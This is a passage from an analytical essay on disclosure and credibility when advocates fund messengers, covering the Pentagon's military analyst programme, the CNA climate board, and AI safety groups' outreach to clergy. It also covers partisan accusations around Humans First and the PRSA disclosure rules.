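The inquiries are less of a vindication than they look, because viewers could learn little from them about whether a general was speaking freely. GAO was applying a ban on government propaganda, which forbids an agency to pay for a message and conceal the payment. In 2005 it found that the Education Department had broken the ban by hiring a commentator to praise a schools law without requiring him to tell his audience he was being paid. The analysts had no such contracts, so their access did not count as payment, however valuable it was. GAO said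 it had not examined whether they told viewers or networks about their business ties. The Department of Defense Inspector General did not examine whether the Pentagon had used them to spread propaganda, because GAO had already ruled on the law.

The finding about profits also relies mainly on what the analysts themselves said. It is hard to reconcile with what Garrett told Barstow, unless Garrett was not among the 35 or gave the one answer that the investigators found ambiguous.

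GAO could not establish what the programme cost. It found that the Pentagon had paid a contractor $1,837,989 over three years to monitor media coverage. The official in charge of that work estimated that about 1% of it concerned the analysts, which would be roughly $18,000.

The analysts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had influenced them. Robert Bevelacqua, a former Green Beret, said it had wanted to move their mouths for them like puppets. Others denied that anyone had influenced them. In *Pentagon IG Clears Military Analyst Program*, Francona (2009), who had been named in Barstow's story, called the story inaccurate and reported that an earlier investigation by the Inspector General had cleared the programme. A week later, the Inspector General withdrew the report of that investigation because its methods could not have produced the evidence it needed. After the final inquiry, analysts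 complained to The Washington Times (2011) that the affair had damaged their reputations.

The Pentagon suspended the programme within weeks of the exposure and later ended it. Congress, which had been renewing the propaganda ban each year, made it permanent for the Pentagon. The Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into whether broadcasters had made the proper disclosures. When Next TV's *Pundit Inquiry Result Still Pending At FCC* appeared, the commission had the networks' answers but no timetable for a conclusion, and it had still not finished in November 2011. None of these bodies measured whether viewers trusted retired officers less after the exposure.

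A separate Pentagon programme suggests that some officers would rather leave than disclose. The Pentagon hired retired generals and admirals as "senior mentors" at up to $330 an hour, and new rules in 2010 required them to report their employers, earnings and shares. Auditors later reviewed 194 mentors in the Navy, the Marine Corps and three commands. POGO's *98 Percent of Former Military Officers Drop Out of Pentagon Program* reports that only 11 had moved to the new terms, and 7 of those resigned before their disclosures were due. But the rules also capped mentors' pay at $179,700 a year and could have limited their work for contractors. Some left for those reasons, so the 98% in the title overstates how much officers dislike disclosure.

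### Eleven generals and admirals on climate change

The CNA Military Advisory Board is the best-known case of retired officers taking up an unexpected subject with a publicly known sponsor. CNA, a nonprofit that researches national security, convened 11 retired three- and four-star officers in September 2006 to study climate change, according to the Wilson Center. CNA (2007), their report, described climate change as a "threat multiplier" that would make unstable regions more unstable. It recommended that the Pentagon plan for this and that the United States help limit the warming.

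CNA put its name on the report and said that it had assembled the panel. It also listed the people who had briefed the officers, including the NASA climate scientist James Hansen and a former president of the primary metals business at Alcoa, an aluminium company. The list includes no prominent climate change sceptic. The officers may therefore have had what Wood calls a knowledge bias, but any reader could see where their knowledge came from.

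The officers also kept to what they knew, setting aside arguments about what causes climate change and explaining how commanders deal with risk. "We never have 100 percent certainty," said Gordon Sullivan, a former Army chief of staff, who warned that something bad happens on the battlefield if you wait for certainty. A reader can accept a general's judgment about risk without trusting him on atmospheric physics. The climate experiment by Bolsen and colleagues later gave some support for having officers stick to security.

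The funding is less well documented than the meetings. A later CNA report, *Powering America's Defense* (2009), lists the Bipartisan Policy Center, the Energy Foundation and the Grayce B. Kerr Foundation as sponsors near the front. It is harder to establish who paid for the 2007 report, or how much. The Washington Times (2014) wrote that the Energy Foundation had financed the board's climate study, but did not make clear which study it meant. The newspaper described the foundation as a global warming activist that wanted a tax on carbon.

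The board outlasted such criticism, at least for its first several years. It had 16 members by July 2014, when its founder, Sherri Goodman, told a Senate committee about its work (Goodman (2014), in *The Cost of Inaction*). Openness may have helped, and so may the choice of donor. The Energy Foundation had an obvious interest in the subject, but nothing in its record would offend soldiers the way Hewlett's grants for abortion rights offended evangelicals. The officers were also advising on planning, not arguing for a war.

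### What AI safety groups have done with clergy

The Future of Life Institute appears to have done the most to reach clergy. It began before 2025, and its *Traditional Religions on AI Futures* lists essays from 2024 on Catholic, Hindu and Jewish approaches to AI and an event with religious leaders in Cambridge. By 2026 it employed a faith liaison for the United States, Brian Boyd, and had opened a grant programme for religious projects with a deadline of 2 February. The institute offered to pay for work that brought particular religious groups into the debate or helped grassroots believers "make their voices heard". Technion's *Religious projects (including research) tackling the challenges posed by the AGI race*, a notice for the university's researchers, put most requests at about $100,000 to $150,000.

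The Institute published the call, so nobody could accuse it of hiding its interest. Applicants could also tell what the Institute hoped to hear, since the money was for averting the risks of rapid AI development and promoting "pro-human" visions of the future. A pastor who thinks those risks are exaggerated would probably not have applied.

An effective altruism website advertised the same call. Its listing, *Request for Proposals, Religious Projects Tackling the Challenges Posed*, carries the tag "Building effective altruism". Whoever chose the tag may have given it little thought, but a hostile reporter could quote it to a congregation. Ball's critics needed only a couple of web searches to connect his campaign with abortion, and an opponent of a church's AI programme could connect it with effective altruism about as easily. Some believers might object to that connection as much as to one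 with abortion.

The Future of Life Institute's *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026), published on 17 July, recommends a $174,000 grant for Organized Intelligence, a Latter-day Saint initiative that discusses AI in light of the church's doctrines. Organized Intelligence is also among the religious signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the Institute organised. It is unclear whether the signature or the grant came first. Both are public, but someone who read only the declaration would assume that Organized Intelligence had no financial link to the Institute.

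The Future of Life Institute also supports a project to write teaching materials for pastors, imams and religious educators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith Launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* names it as a supporter in the opening paragraph. The pilot covers evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle, and the Institute for Security and Technology says it will teach both the threats and the opportunities of AI. The teaching reaches congregations through their clergy, who can easily find out who paid for it, but congregants will know only if the clergy tell them or the printed materials include it.

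In June 2026 the Institute's religion team also brought religious leaders, computer scientists and policy specialists to Washington to discuss *Magnifica Humanitas*, the Vatican's encyclical on AI. Vish and Khan, who work for the same Institute for Security and Technology that is writing the teaching materials, describe the gathering in *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (2026) and say plainly who convened it. That month the G20 Interfaith Forum's *Religious Leaders and AI Experts Launch Summer Series* (2026), a press release for eight online talks, quoted Will Jones of the Future of Life Institute praising religious leaders. The quotation isn't evidence of funding, but the same few organisations keep appearing together, and an outsider could easily count them as more separate voices than they are.

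Not all religious interest in AI comes from this network, as the table shows.

| Speaker or project | Known help from an AI safety organisation |
|---|---|
| Organized Intelligence | A $174,000 grant |
| Teaching materials for pastors and imams | Financial or other support |
| Religious leaders at the June meeting in Washington | An invitation |
| The archbishop of San Francisco and the head of the National Association of Evangelicals, at the Pro-Human Assembly | A place on the programme |
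| The ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 | None known |
| The Vatican, in *Magnifica Humanitas* | None known |
| Faith-and-AI projects backed by the University of Notre Dame | None known |

"None known" doesn't rule out a backer, because a private briefing leaves no public trace. But the Vatican has its own money and a long tradition of teaching on human dignity and work, so its encyclical is probably the best religious example of organic convergence. The archbishop may well have held his views before anyone invited him, in which case the invitation only determined where he expressed them.

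The Notre Dame projects are a useful comparison because their money comes from the Lilly Endowment, which has long supported American religion. The university's Institute for Ethics and the Common Good received more than 160 grant applications. Religious organisations therefore want to work on AI even when no safety group is paying, although some applicants may have been more interested in the grant than in AI. Advocates who worry about how their own funding looks could leave some of this work to a donor that believers already know.

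AI companies are courting clergy as well. The Arab Times (2026) reported that Anthropic, which it described as the most assertive company in this respect, consulted religious and ethics leaders on the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. Boyd told reporters that such efforts had "some aspect of PR". He was probably right, though his own employer also wants something from religious leaders. A minister who speaks about AI after advising an AI company has the kind of commercial connection that people usually look for in a retired officer.

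### A thin record for officers

There is much less to report about retired officers. No AI safety organisation appears to have a military counterpart to Boyd's post, or a grant programme for veterans like the one for religious groups. The most prominent officer to support the cause publicly is probably Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In October 2025 he signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public supports it. There is no sign that anyone paid him, but the Institute wrote the statement, and his signature is little evidence of how he reached his view.

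The shortage may be partly due to what officers could lose. McCaffrey stopped getting invitations after he criticised the conduct of the Iraq war, though commanders in the field continued to see him. A retired officer who warns about AI today would take a position that the Pentagon's leaders associate with a movement they have publicly attacked. More than half of the television analysts had ties to defence contractors, and although they were not typical officers, anyone with similar business interests has a good reason to keep quiet.

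For the same reason, a warning from such an officer would be stronger evidence. A general who sits on the board of a company that sells AI weapons, and still says the army should not field them, is speaking against a financial interest. The same warning is much weaker evidence if the company sells the older weapons that AI would replace. Advocates should therefore check a general's board seats before asking for a speech.

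## How reporters and political opponents judge funded messengers

If an advocate doesn't check a general's board seats, a reporter or an opponent probably will. They will also look up who funds the general's group, who founded it and where its staff used to work. These checks can show who supports a messenger, but they show much less about what the messenger believes. Even so, people on both sides of the AI debate often take such support as proof that the messenger is insincere.

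### Politico on the congressional fellows

In 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* investigated the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. The three senators who led on AI for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal had one who came straight from OpenAI.

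The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for such staff. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask Open Philanthropy's involvement.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks from AI, and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 which said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said that the fellowship welcomed "ideological diversity" and that candidates did not have to share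 any worldview. Mentioning the funder's interest probably affected who applied, though it was not a test of belief. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

Politico had less evidence about what the fellows did once they arrived. It cited an Open Philanthropy web page that listed "drafting legislation" among their tasks, and photographs of two fellows at a closed Senate meeting. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which mainly concerns semiconductors. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. Both had a reason to play down an outsider's influence, so their statements aren't conclusive.

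Some critics in the article suspected that the network would help AI companies. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, feared that it would lead Congress to require licences for advanced AI, which would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller rivals. By 2026 conservative critics were describing similar fellowships as part of a campaign against the Trump administration. The records of who paid whom support both accounts equally well, which suggests that the critics supplied the motives themselves.

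### Clues and their limits

Incorporation papers are the hardest clue to dispute. They show that Center for AI Safety staff set up Humans First, whereas E&E News' *The right rises against data centers* says its chair, Amy Kremer, founded it. But the papers don't show whose idea the group was, and Joe Allen was using its name as a slogan months before the filing.

Reporters also look at where people used to work. Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* noted that Nick Beckstead, who leads the Secure AI Project, had spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, and that the project's policy director had worked there too. It also noted that Dustin Moskovitz is a major Democratic donor and that the project does not disclose its own donors. The project replied that it supports legislators of both parties. A former job is decent evidence of a shared outlook, since people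 tend to work for organisations they agree with, but it is weaker evidence that the former employer directs their current work, and weaker still that the employer's donor does.

Critics also judge a group by its software. Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, found from Humans First's privacy policy that it used Action Network, a service marketed as a tool for building "progressive" power. Berrien wrote in the Daily Wire that a genuinely right-leaning organisation would be unlikely to choose it. But Humans First began with a progressive half, whose organisers may well have picked the software before the group changed its label. If so, the choice reflects the group's past and isn't evidence of Kremer's opinions.

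Identical wording is better evidence of coordination if the shared text is long. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, found suspicious similarities in posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, who all opposed a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. A short shared phrase proves very little, because it may just be a cliché. That is probably why Politico in 2023 and Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, both wrote of a "sprawling network".

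Requests for secrecy and evasive answers attract reporters' attention, with some justification. Politico obtained an email in which Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, circulated a plan to license AI and asked recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND said the document was not yet final, but by his own account Alstott had shown it to about 40 congressional staffers. Humans First did not tell Transformer whether it had other funders, which is harder to interpret. A group might be hiding a donor, protecting one who asked for privacy, or ignoring a reporter it dislikes.

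### How outlets described Humans First

On 18 May 2026 the Washington Examiner published two quite different descriptions of Humans First. *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* called the group conservative without discussing the label further. The paper's political newsletter asked whether Kremer might be the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement that effective altruists had launched. A longer comparison, which includes The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026), shows the same split. The Times article gave both the label and the origin in two sentences.

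| Outlet | Description of Humans First | Where its funding or origin appears |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News, March | A group that "calls itself nonpartisan" | About three quarters of the way through, after the accusations and denials |
| The New York Times, spring | "A conservative anti-A.I. group" | In the next sentence |
| Washington Examiner, news story, May | "Conservative group" | Not where the story introduces the group |
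| Washington Examiner, newsletter, May | A conservative group with "odd origins" | In the headline and throughout |
| Axios, June | "A conservative organization" | Not where the story introduces the group |
| Berrien in the Daily Wire, June | An organisation that "poses as conservative" | Nowhere |
| Transformer, August | A nonpartisan group that became "purely conservative" | In the middle, with a disclosure about Transformer's own funder |

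Semafor, which covered the group's bus tour in September, identified Kremer in its headline by her seat on the Republican National Committee.

The outlets that called the group conservative were mostly reporting an event, such as a letter or a protest, and only briefly identified who was behind it. The label favours the group because it describes the current leader and leaves out the founders. Jordan Schachtel of The Dossier himself accused the group of astroturfing. The Examiner's newsletter attributed the word to some of Trump's allies, and Transformer attributed it to people who want faster AI development.

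The Daily Wire's omission is the strangest, because Berrien relied on NBC's reporting for the left-wing backgrounds of the group's organisers but did not mention the Center for AI Safety or its loan, which NBC had also reported. The article made one of the harshest accusations and left out the best evidence for it. Perhaps a group secretly run by the left was a better story for its readers than one started by a research nonprofit.

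Reporters also disagreed about what they saw. NBC counted close to 75 people "of many political stripes" at the Manhattan town hall in March, while Spitfire News counted more than 50, most of them apparently liberal. According to the Examiner's newsletter, Allen represented MAGA conservatives that evening. NBC's account made the alliance look broader than Spitfire News's did.

Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also funded the Center for AI Safety, and Transformer disclosed this conflict of interest. Its article still reported the unpaid loan, Kremer's refusal to disclose its size, and protesters who seemed to know little about the group beyond its name. In a separate article on secrecy in election spending, Transformer criticised safety groups and credited the pro-industry committee Leading the Future for naming all its donors. These are good signs of independence, but a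 funder might also influence which stories an outlet never writes, and readers can't check for that.

When asked to comment for Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, pointed out that Open Philanthropy and other organisations tied to effective altruism had funded or employed the publication's staff. These ties are a fair reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make any of its claims false.

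### Sacks's claim that donors manufactured distrust

The broadest accusation is that funders have increased the public's distrust of AI as a whole. In November 2025 David Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. According to Roytburg, Sacks offered the gap as evidence that "propaganda money" from effective altruists had reshaped the American debate.

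The two countries differ in too many ways for the gap to show what any one donor achieved. Americans had not become most afraid of whatever the donors paid to publicise. If they had, that would be better evidence of the donors' influence. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. The Seismic Foundation found that the public ranks human extinction last among its worries about AI, which supports him.

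Populists in both parties were already angry about Trump's AI policy before Humans First existed, as Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* described that same November. Sacks may still have had a point about the experts and officials whom the donors spent years cultivating, and his claim would be harder to dismiss for 2026, when safety groups began to advertise widely.

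### Where the $5.9 billion comes from

In late April 2026 the Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, published a report on effective altruist donors and people connected to Anthropic. *The $43 Billion Machine*, the group's summary of the report, says that this "donor class" has already deployed $5.9 billion. About two thirds of that, $3.9 billion, is grants from Coefficient Giving. The summary also counts more than $611 million in political giving but does not itemise the rest.

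Most of that $3.9 billion probably had nothing to do with AI. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient as a major force in global public health and animal welfare. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement, puts the major donors' combined spending on existential risk from AI at more than $1 billion. Bull Moose's donors also include Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and Reed Hastings of Netflix, who are better known for supporting Democrats than for effective altruism.

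The other $37.8 billion in the "machine" is money that people have pledged but not yet given. It makes up 86% of the combined total, and much of it depends on what Anthropic's founders eventually get for their shares.

Others repeated the $5.9 billion figure without its qualifications. In *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, Buzzetti rounded it up to $6 billion and said that all of it had supported "Democrats and left-wing causes", a description that would include any malaria grants in the total. The New York Post then presented the $5.9 billion as evidence that "doomers have been spending a fortune", in a passage that Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes and criticises.

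Bull Moose's own documents are inconsistent about what the 99.8% figure covers. According to the summary, 99.8% of the $611 million went to Democrats. Buzzetti, the group's president, applies the percentage only to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees. Both could be true by coincidence, but it's more likely that someone misdescribed the number.

Bull Moose has a stronger case about the donors' politics. It reports that Moskovitz gave $135 million in political donations, all to Democrats. A conservative can reasonably want to know that before trusting a group that Moskovitz's foundation supports. But that doesn't mean the group's Republican staff are secretly Democrats.

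### The accusers' backers

Pixel Envy reports that Bull Moose shares an address and financial ties with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which a former Trump chief of staff oversees and to which Trump gave $1 million. Those ties would explain a partisan report, but they aren't evidence that an AI company paid for one. Bull Moose has also attacked Google's conduct in its antitrust trial, which a simple front for the technology industry probably wouldn't have done.

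The Innovation Council is closer to the policy it defends. In July posts, it celebrated the first anniversary of Trump's AI Action Plan and mocked the turnout at Humans First's protests, saying that people "aren't buying it". The Townhall article that WCBM reposted embedded both posts. Taylor Budowich, a longtime Trump adviser, leads the affiliated Innovation Council Action, and Schachtel is its senior policy adviser. Some crowds were small, as the Council said, but they were a poor guide to public opinion. In November the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

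Leading the Future names its donors but is less open about its spending. Birnbaum (2026) reported for Bloomberg that the Campaign Legal Center had filed a complaint against two committees Leading the Future finances. The complaint accuses them of hiding who received over 90% of their spending by routing it through new Delaware companies with no public presence. A reporter who found a safety group doing this would write about it.

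The difference in money between the two sides is less clear than either suggests. By Gage's count, safety and populist committees had spent $44.4 million on the midterms by 6 November, compared with $27.9 million from committees on the industry's side, although Kremer told Transformer that "Big Tech has all the money". Those figures cover only AI-focused super PACs and exclude lobbying, on which the companies may well spend more.

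Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) is the most systematic attempt to turn the accusation back on the accusers. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X from dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety advocates. He sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". Posts using each line of attack rose sharply right after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or the White House.

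This is good evidence that people with a stake in the outcome amplified the attacks. It is weaker evidence of a plan, because the industry's supporters would have replied to a thread with 173 million views at the same time even if nobody had organised them. Johnston chose accounts that were already promoting the attacks, so we can't tell from his data what share of all criticism came from insiders. He acknowledges that some of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties, including the conservative commentator Mike Adams. Some critics on the left also took part, because they regard fear of AI as industry hype. Johnston works for a group that campaigns against AI companies' conduct, and an opponent could use his method to make safety advocates look just as coordinated.

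Tracking links are stronger evidence than timing. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X whose links to articles passed through an address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing firm. Under its terms, Urban Legend pays creators for clicks and similar actions. At least two dozen of the campaigns concerned AI. Most posts disclosed no payment, though one was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI.

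Some of the links led to Schachtel's articles, which Model Republic treats as a connection to Innovation Council Action. But anyone can pay to promote an article, so this doesn't prove that his organisation did. Three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI, and Urban Legend, which declined to comment, seems to work for clients who disagree with each other.

### From a true grant to a false conclusion

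The Center for AI Safety did receive the grants, and it did help start Humans First. Those facts help explain why a larger public heard Kremer on AI, since without the Center she would have had no such group to lead, but they don't show that she is pretending.

Accusers often turn a report of a grant into a charge of pretence by changing a word or two. Townhall quoted a Fox News passage saying that Humans First had enlisted the help of Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists, but its own sentence put that network "behind" Humans First, as if the helpers were in charge. The Examiner's newsletter wrote that Humans First grew out of a project of the Center and that "its early funding" came from Open Philanthropy. Readers could easily conclude that Open Philanthropy had funded Humans First directly, which nobody has shown.

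The newsletter's phrase "witting or unwitting" combines two accusations that need different evidence. A witting front knowingly serves someone else's purpose and deceives her audience about it, while an unwitting one means everything she says and can be faulted at most for poor judgement about her allies. Kremer told Transformer that she had not known what effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier. If that is true, she was not a witting front, but it is a little more plausible that she was an unwitting one.

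Bull Moose accuses the donors of hiring "enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship" while Democrats keep control. This accusation is even harder to answer, because an organisation with no Republicans would look partisan, and by this reasoning one that hires them looks deceitful. It can be tested only by checking whether the Republicans can change the policy, for instance by looking for demands that the donors would not have made. Humans First's proposal for visa restrictions may be one such demand.

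The accusers should be judged by the same standard. Schachtel's position at Innovation Council Action doesn't show that he disbelieves what he writes, and he was right about the incorporation papers. Adelstein made a similar point about the safety side, saying that agreement among some wealthy people about a risk "isn't an argument against it".

### What the coverage reveals about readers

Very little of this reporting shows what readers believed. NBC counted more than 21 million views of the post in which Sacks called Humans First "a censorship power play", but a view may only mean that someone scrolled past it.

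The polls cited in these stories don't show whether the attacks reduced trust in the organisations that talk about AI, because none of them asked about it. Forlini reports that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began attacking effective altruism, and Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling which suggests that AI gained more public attention in one week that September than in the previous year. But Coxon's resignation and warnings from the heads of AI companies came in the same weeks, so the rise might have been steeper without the attacks. People can also become more afraid of AI while losing trust in every organisation that talks about it.

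Routine accusations could make audiences discount honest groups, as the experiment with politically active park rangers suggests. They could also become uninformative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one advocacy group in five is a front group. If critics accuse 90% of the front groups but only 10% of the honest ones, a listener who hears an accusation should raise the probability that the group is a front from 20% to 69%. If critics still accuse 90% of the front groups but also 80% of the honest ones, the probability rises only to 22%. A listener who knows how freely critics make the charge will then trust an accused group only slightly less, even if it really is a front.

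## Whether open support can keep a messenger credible

If critics call almost every safety group a front, a group that names its donors may get the same headlines as one that hides them. It still has reason to be open, because many listeners never see those critics, and because opponents' unfairness doesn't excuse misleading the people it hopes to persuade.

### Four policies

Advocates could leave officers, pastors and conservatives alone. The best argument for this is that unexpected messengers easily lose their credibility. In the earlier arithmetic, secretly recruiting one potential speaker in ten cut the weight of everyone's word by three quarters, volunteers included. Advocates who recruit nobody protect the credibility of people who would have spoken anyway. But people often keep quiet for reasons other than doubt. The pastor of a small church may not be able to afford a week in Washington,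 and a retired general may not know whom to call. If nobody helps them, the public will hear mostly from speakers who have money, fame or a company behind them.

A more active policy is to offer information and introductions but no money. A pastor can then disagree with a briefing without risking a grant. But the Pentagon didn't pay its television analysts to speak, and it still had influence over them because they valued their access. An introduction to a senator may be worth more to a consultant than a fee. A briefing can also be slanted, though advocates can reduce this by including their best critics and letting the officer pick some of the experts. Even then, the messenger gets no money for staff or travel, so this policy suits an occasional speaker better than someone who leads an organisation.

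Advocates who want lasting work can fund it openly and put the messenger's independence in writing. Listeners then know about the money and can allow for it, and opponents have less to uncover. But even if the contract forbids the funder from giving instructions, the messenger can still guess what the funder would like. For example, a colonel whose grant ends in December may soften a criticism in October without being asked.

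Some funders will prefer to give money quietly, and they have a serious argument. Many conservatives have learned to dismiss anything connected with effective altruism, whether or not the warning is right. A funder might say that disclosure would only trigger this prejudice and leave listeners less informed about AI. The funder could add that keeping quiet about a grant seems a minor concession if the danger is human extinction.

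### Why quiet funding fails

Hiding a sponsor is risky because a messenger may be useful for years, and the chance of exposure builds up over that time. A 5% chance each year comes to about 23% over five years. In the earlier example of an officer's warning, which used invented figures, hiding the sponsor stopped being worthwhile once the chance of exposure reached 20%. This objection doesn't apply to a funder who is sure of never getting caught, but the objection from honesty still does.

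The Public Relations Society of America (PRSA) code of ethics requires members to reveal the sponsors of the causes they represent. It lists a "grass roots" campaign on behalf of an undisclosed interest group as an example of improper conduct. A PRSA discussion guide includes such a case for members to work through, in which a client asks a firm to organise a group called Citizens Advocating for Affordable Transit and leave out the sponsor's name.

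PRSA's *Engaging in the Use of Deceptive Practices While Representing Front Groups* (2004) treats helping hidden sponsors of individuals or groups as malpractice, even when it is lawful. Members can't use a good cause as an excuse either. The invented examples include a gun control group called the National Association for School Safety and a campaign for a higher minimum wage.

The rules for paid speakers are stricter still. After a scandal over newspaper columnists who had taken government money, PRSA's *Disclosure by Expert Commentators and Professional Spokespersons of Payments or Financial Interests* (2005) required everyone in the chain of payment to disclose it themselves rather than leave that to reporters. They must do so in the same public forum where the speaker comments, either beforehand or at the same time. By that standard, the Future of Life Institute should also mention its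 grant to Organized Intelligence on the Pro-Human AI Declaration's website.

The code binds only PRSA's members, and most AI safety advocates aren't in PRSA. It is still useful evidence of what the profession considers indefensible, because public relations firms would earn more under a looser rule.

A simpler test for everyone is whether the sponsor could publish the whole arrangement without changing what the audience believes. Open funding passes because the audience already knows about it. A briefing passes if the officer mentions it, and CNA went further by listing the people who had briefed its generals. Quiet funding fails because a funder needs secrecy only if disclosure would change what the audience believes, and in that case the funder is benefiting from a false belief.

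The test should cover only information about why a messenger is speaking and who chose her words. An audience might also think less of a general if it knew about her divorce, but she has no duty to announce that.

A funder who expects listeners to react unfairly to its involvement can explain why the reaction would be unfair, but it shouldn't decide for them that they are better off not knowing. OpenAI could have said that child-safety groups would unfairly reject good proposals if they knew it was behind the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, but few AI safety advocates would accept that argument from OpenAI.

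Donors sometimes have good reasons for privacy, such as fear of harassment. PRSA's *Disclosure* (2018) accepts some silence, for instance about private data or under a court order, but warns that silence without a recognised rule behind it carries "great risk". An organisation could keep such a donor anonymous and still give listeners most of the information they need by disclosing roughly how much the donor gave, the donor's occupation and what else the donor supports.

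### What independence requires

The best protection for a messenger's credibility is a public record of similar views from before the funding, so advocates should search old speeches and articles before looking for impressive careers. A pastor who was sincerely convinced by a briefing will have no such record, but the advocate can let the pastor build one by speaking or writing unpaid for a while before anyone mentions a grant.

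The same reasoning favours old organisations over new ones. Pfau and colleagues call the difference between honest third-party endorsement and front groups subtle. Honest endorsement comes from groups that people already know and trust, while sponsors usually create front groups to conceal their own involvement. A funder who wants veterans to discuss AI could offer money to an existing veterans' association, whose members can refuse it.

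It is easier for a contract to settle who controls the message. The funder can agree to see a speech only after the speaker has given it, or to correct only factual errors beforehand. The speaker should also be free to turn down events and to change his or her mind. Being free to change one's mind matters most, because a colonel who must keep warning about AI whatever the evidence shows is no longer giving a judgement.

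A right to criticise the funder means little if using it ends the funding. Paying for two years in advance would protect that right better than a sentence about academic freedom. Debt makes a messenger less free to criticise, which is one reason Humans First's unpaid loan matters even if nobody at the Center for AI Safety ever mentions it. Outsiders will be most convinced if the messenger has already publicly opposed the funder on something the funder cares about.

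Having several donors makes it easier to lose one. If five donors give equal amounts, offending one costs a fifth of the budget. But the donors also have to be independent of each other. Five effective altruists who share an adviser may all leave in the same month, and a critic could fairly treat them as a single donor.

Finally, the messenger should disclose the support before anyone asks. At the Manhattan town hall, Humans First's organiser explained the group's origins only when a reporter asked. In its 2018 guidance, PRSA calls disclosure perishable and says it loses value after delay, denial or exposure. This claim rests on professional experience, not an experiment, but it is plausible. Volunteering an awkward fact, rather than confirming it after a newspaper has printed it, gives listeners a small reason to trust the rest of what the messenger says.

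### Whether disclosure marks the speaker as bought

Many advocates fear that an audience will stop listening when it hears the words "paid for by". The earlier arithmetic partly supports them. Suppose, as before, that one potential speaker in ten is a recruit, and that recruits check the evidence before they agree to speak. When listeners can't tell recruits from volunteers, hearing either one raises their confidence that the warning is right from 20% to 58%. If every recruit discloses being recruited, hearing a recruit raises it only to 43%, but hearing a volunteer raises it to 71%.

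So disclosure weakens the sponsored speaker's effect, but confidence still more than doubles. Disclosure also helps the volunteers, because nobody mistakes them for recruits. A funder who cares about everyone giving the warning should count that benefit too.

A speaker can limit the damage to her credibility by disclosing more than her sponsor's name. A general could tell her audience that a group that wants limits on AI paid for her flight and gave her $5,000, that it hasn't seen her speech, and that she published the same opinion in 2021. That takes about fifteen seconds and gives listeners both the reason for suspicion and the evidence against it. If she gives only the group's name, an opponent will tell them the other details.

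Audiences might react badly even to openly disclosed support. The experiments on naming a sponsor had mixed results, and none involved AI safety money. If disclosure made a general no more persuasive than a researcher, advocates would have a good reason to stop funding generals, but not to hide the funding.

### Public First Action

Public First Action is a much larger test of open support than any single speaker. Two former congressmen, Republican Chris Stewart of Utah and Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma, founded it in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. It is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, and it gives money to three super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but must name their donors. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, Stewart leads Defending Our Values,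 which backs Republicans, and Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats. The third, Public First PAC, works with both parties.

Carson said in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) that the nonprofit had more than $50 million by April 2026. Axios reported that it had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. Anthropic had given $20 million in February, and it announced another $20 million on 21 July (Anthropic, 2026). If nobody else gave between 30 June and 21 July, Anthropic's share of the total rose from about a quarter to about two fifths.

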